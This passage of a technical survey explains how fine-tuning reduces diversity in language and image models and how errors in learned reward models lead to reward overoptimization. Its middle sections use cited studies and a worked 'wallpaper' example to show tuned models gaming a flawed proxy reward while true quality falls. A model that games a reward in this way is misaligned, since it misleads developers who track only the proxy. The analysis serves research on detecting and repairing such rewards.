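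### When does the loss happen?

A third explanation is that the algorithm collapses onto a few answers even though the objective doesn't favour them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that if policy-gradient training with a KL penalty converges, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. A change in those proportions would therefore point to the algorithm or to incomplete training. Without the penalty, this guarantee doesn't hold, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling as training continued.

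This doesn't seem to be the main cause of the Olmo models' loss of diversity. Their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, at least in the Think and Instruct versions, yet it changed average diversity by only about 5 points in either direction. It did more damage on particular tasks, removing 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A stronger penalty can help on one task and hurt on another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replay, which retrains a model on correct solutions it found earlier. On a meal-planning task, the strongest penalty kept more variety than replay and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts, 83% against 80%. On a mathematical task, the same penalty again kept more variety, but it cut the success rate to 21%, against 82% for replay.

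Most of the loss in Think happened during SFT, before any ranked pairs or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show the same pattern in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Its diversity score for poem continuations fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during SFT and then to 10.8% during DPO. About 70% of the loss came before DPO, so raters' preferences in the DPO stage can't directly explain that part. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because many SFT examples come from models that developers had already tuned to please people.

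Narrow examples are a simpler explanation for this early loss. A model that learns from two teachers will tend to write like them, even if nobody rewards it. Specific clichés can have a similar origin. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more models, though they caution that Instruct, despite its broader sources, ended up no more varied than Think.

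### Getting variety back without retraining

Tuned models can still produce much of the variety missing from their default output. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poem continuations and the probability of each, its diversity score stayed around 30% through every stage of tuning. After DPO, that was nearly three times its score with an ordinary request and about two thirds of the base model's. In tests on other models, poem quality stayed about the same. Much of the loss of variety with ordinary requests was therefore avoidable.

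Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but they tested a different change. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, which made the answers less accurate and hardly more varied.

Asking for several outputs at once may matter more than asking for their probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' human study, 30 annotators per task rated how different the two outputs in a pair were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar. Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it listed several, and 3.01 when it listed several with probabilities.

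## How much of the loss comes from errors in the learned objective?

Errors in the reward do very little harm under light tuning, but under heavy tuning they can account for most of the loss. The comparisons with a frontier so far assume that the reward is a true measure of what users want. Usually it is only a proxy, a reward model that scores some outputs incorrectly. Tuning makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Past a certain point, a model can become both less natural and worse at following instructions, so the lost naturalness is no longer part of a tradeoff.

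### How a reward model learns

People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}},$$

so a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences matter, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

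Reward models that agree about ordinary responses can disagree about the ones that tuning favours. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning within each set. The smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement.

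Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, an error has probably raised the score of the highest-scoring response. If errors are independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. In that case, true quality still rises with the score. It can fall only if some of the highest scores belong to bad outputs.

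### One overrated picture in ten thousand

Suppose that once in 10,000 pictures, the bakery model fills the frame with the word BAKERY, repeated like wallpaper. The true reward is 1 for a correct sign, which appears in 25% of pictures, and 0 for a garbled sign or wallpaper. The learned reward is the same, except that it gives wallpaper a 2.

The exponential tilt multiplies the base probability of a correct sign by $e^{1/\lambda}$ and that of wallpaper by $e^{2/\lambda}$.

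| λ | Correct signs, perfect reward | Correct signs, flawed reward | Wallpaper, flawed reward | Average learned reward | KL from base, flawed reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 0.01% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 71.0% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 0.224 | 96.7% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.15 | 99.6% | 75.9% | 23.8% | 1.24 | 2.68 |
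| 0.1 | 99.99% | 10.2% | 89.8% | 1.90 | 8.08 |

At λ = 0.5, the error in the learned reward has little effect. The model gets 71% of signs correct, and its divergence from the base model is within 0.01 nats of the minimum needed for that accuracy. At λ = 0.1, nine in ten pictures are wallpaper, and correct signs are rarer than before tuning. The divergence is 8.08 nats, although perfect spelling requires only 1.39. The learned reward keeps rising as λ falls, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

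With a perfect reward, better adherence always makes the pictures less natural. Going from 96.7% to 99.6% correct signs reduces naturalness by another 0.15 nats. With the flawed reward, this tradeoff holds only up to about λ = 0.224, where adherence peaks. Beyond that, tuning less produces both more correct signs and more natural pictures.

### What the theorems on flawed rewards show

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the error as $N = \tilde r - r^*$, the learned reward minus the true one. Compare the optimal model for the true reward, $q^*$, with the optimal model for the learned reward at the same λ. The second model multiplies the probability of each output under $q^*$ by

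$$w(y) = \frac{e^{N(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[e^{N/\lambda}]}.$$

Their Proposition 3 expresses the resulting loss of true reward as a covariance under the base model, which simplifies to $-\mathrm{Cov}_{q^*}(r^*, w)$. The loss is large when the overrated outputs are bad. In the bakery case at λ = 0.1, $q^*$ would produce wallpaper 18 times in a billion. The error multiplies the odds of wallpaper by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, raising them to almost nine to one.

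The weight $e^{N/\lambda}$ grows exponentially with the error. The paper describes the loss as growing this way, but strictly it doesn't, because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward. A large error can also be harmless. For example, a learned reward that doubled every true score would have the same effect as halving λ, so the model would move further along the frontier without leaving it.

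Proposition 4 bounds how much true reward can change when one reward replaces another. The bound is a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards, averaged over the base model's outputs. In the bakery case the root-mean-square error is only 0.02, but the constant can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $B$ is the highest absolute score. With $B = 2$, the bound is 0.47 at λ = 1, where the actual loss is 0.0002. At λ = 0.1 the bound is about 20 quadrillion, so a small average error on the base model's outputs guarantees almost nothing about a heavily tuned model.

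Monteiro Paes and colleagues also explain how such errors can remain after perfect training. Suppose raters compare answers that use web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding half a point to every search answer and subtracting half a point from every memory answer doesn't change the difference between any two compared answers, so training can't correct the shift. At λ = 0.2, this multiplies the tuned model's odds of searching by $e^5$, or 148. They conclude that reward models need data on how strongly people prefer one answer. That may help, but the error in this example comes from the lack of comparisons between the two groups. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who choose an answer already shows how strongly they prefer it, so enough comparisons between the groups would determine the shift.

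### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that as the number of models $n$ grows, tuning on their average approaches tuning on the average over infinitely many such models. The expected difference in true reward shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the models' errors cancel on average, the average over infinitely many models is the true reward. Otherwise, it still contains the error the models share.

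Suppose one of ten reward models overrates the wallpaper by 2 and the other nine are right. Averaging their scores reduces the error to 0.2. At λ = 0.1, that error multiplies the odds of wallpaper by 7.4 instead of 485 million, so the wallpaper almost disappears. If all ten models make the same mistake, nine in ten pictures are still wallpaper.

These results are theoretical, but earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues fit them well. Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed, and both worked better than single models. All the members of an ensemble shared the faults that remained. Summarisers tuned for factual consistency wrote too little, those tuned for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused stock formats.

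### Does true reward always fall in the end?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction once. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite them as having proved that true reward inevitably declines under aggressive tuning, but the theorem allows steady improvement as well as a rise followed by a fall.

Even this claim can't hold for every true reward. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of learned reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average quality of best-of-$n$ then rises from 0.40 at $n=1$ to 0.61 at $n=3$, falls to 0.05 at $n=50$, and rises again to 0.63 at $n=1{,}000$. The claim does hold for best-of-$n$ if quality changes direction at most once as the learned reward rises.

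In that case a developer can look for the single peak, as Khalaf and colleagues do with a one-time sample of trusted scores. In one test they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the learned reward misleading only for the top 5%. A softened best-of-$n$, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, got about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version once $n$ reached about 50.

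The rise and fall first became a measured curve in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human labels were expensive. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

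$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the curve and had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

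*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. Correcting for response length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall in that reward, and may have made it worse.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, no method can gain more than

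$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data set the second limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the rest are unknown. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further departure from the base model has little left to gain.

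Their experiment covered that range of $M$, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and one proportional to $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. The evidence that peak reward grows slowly with $M$ is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

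One step in the proof by Aouad and colleagues suggests that a fall in true reward may be avoidable. If each response's learned score is its average true reward given the comparisons, then average learned reward equals average true reward for any system tuned on those comparisons. Optimising the learned reward therefore can't lower true reward on average. In their model, limited data alone would make true reward level off. It would fall only if some scores were higher than the evidence justifies, and a better reward model could avoid such scores.

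### Repairing the rewards of image models

Some image rewards penalise detail that the prompt doesn't mention. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to CLIP, a network that compares images with text, and to rewards built on similar networks. The paper likens the CLIP score to the information that image and prompt share, divided by the square root of the product of their total information. If prompt and image each hold 4 units and share all of them, the score is 1. If the image holds 12 more units of texture and background, the score drops to 0.5, even though the image still shows everything the user asked for. The formula is only an analogy, but the scores changed as it predicts. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated images from expanded prompts, the CLIP score against the original prompt fell from 0.340 to 0.326,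 while an aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. PickScore, which is trained on human preferences, barely changed (22.03 to 22.01).

Tuning that model directly on the CLIP score, which was meant to measure adherence, made both adherence and appearance much worse. Its score on GenEval, which tests objects, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13, and its aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

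Ba and colleagues trained two replacements on 360,000 sets of three images. One, ICT, measures how fully an image contains what the prompt describes and doesn't penalise extra content. The other, HP, scores the image without the prompt. Tuning on ICT raised the GenEval score to 0.71. In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, images from the HP-tuned model beat the original model's 70.9% of the time.

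The overall accuracy of the new rewards is less convincing. Combined, they ranked 88.8% of test pairs correctly, against 79.0% for PickScore, but two thirds of that average comes from pairs in which the picture from the expanded prompt was assumed to be better. On the pairs that people had ranked, PickScore was correct 74.8% of the time and the combined rewards 66.4%.

A score for a whole picture can also miss small defects. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM* (not the Liu groups of the earlier sections), studied this in super-resolution. They tuned three models on CLIP-IQA, a network that gives each picture one quality score, and tested them on four sets of photographs. In all twelve combinations CLIP-IQA rose, while three other automatic quality scores fell. These are the results for one model, DiT4SR, on one test set:

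| Reward used in tuning | Distance from original (LPIPS, lower is better) | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.550 | 68.07 | 0.661 | 3.98 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.332 | 0.596 | 66.79 | 0.642 | 3.86 |
| FinPercep-RM | 0.302 | 0.598 | 70.89 | 0.678 | 4.29 |

FinPercep-RM adds a map of where the defects are, and its overall score depends on the map. To train it, the researchers pasted patches of super-resolved images into the original photographs 30,000 times. The network learned to find the patches and to rank the original first, the patched picture second and the fully super-resolved one last. The stricter reward made tuning unstable, so they started with plain CLIP-IQA and gradually introduced the finer-grained scoring. On another test set, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score was 71.83 before tuning, 71.98 after tuning without this schedule, and 73.46 after tuning with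 it.

By these measures, tuning on CLIP-IQA made the restorations less accurate and less natural, while tuning on the repaired reward improved both accuracy and naturalness. The original model was therefore not at the limit where improving one requires worsening the other.

### How to find the cause

Changing the reward and the training algorithm separately can show which one causes a loss. Liu and colleagues tuned DiT4SR with three algorithms. All three lowered its MANIQA score from 0.632 to between 0.602 and 0.615 when the reward was CLIP-IQA, and raised it to between 0.645 and 0.658 when the reward was FinPercep-RM. This is good evidence that the CLIP-IQA reward, rather than the algorithms, caused the drop, though a developer can run this test only after building a better reward.

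More often, developers check the tuned model with a second reward. If the first reward keeps rising while the second falls, the first is probably wrong. If both rise while naturalness falls, better adherence may require that loss, or the algorithm may reduce naturalness more than necessary. But two rewards can easily share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select outputs and found that other reward models with the same pretraining overrated those outputs, compared with models pretrained separately.

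They therefore added a held-out evaluator, a language model not trained on the preference data, and gave it each pair of responses in both orders. Such an evaluator also makes errors, and it may measure different qualities. When Ba and colleagues tuned on PickScore, for instance, ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose while the CLIP score fell. CLIP penalises extra detail, so the lower score alone doesn't prove that the pictures got worse. The fall in GenEval's colour accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.74, is better evidence that they did.

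Human judgment is closest to what the reward is meant to measure, but it is expensive and misses rare faults. If 0.2% of pictures are wallpaper, as at λ = 0.5 in the example, a study of 300 pictures is more likely than not to include none.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the reweighting used to estimate the frontier can also test a reward before any tuning. Developers reweight the base model's outputs with the learned reward and check whether a trusted score improves. This would reveal the wallpaper problem if the sample included some wallpaper, but a sample of 1,000 pictures would include none 90% of the time.
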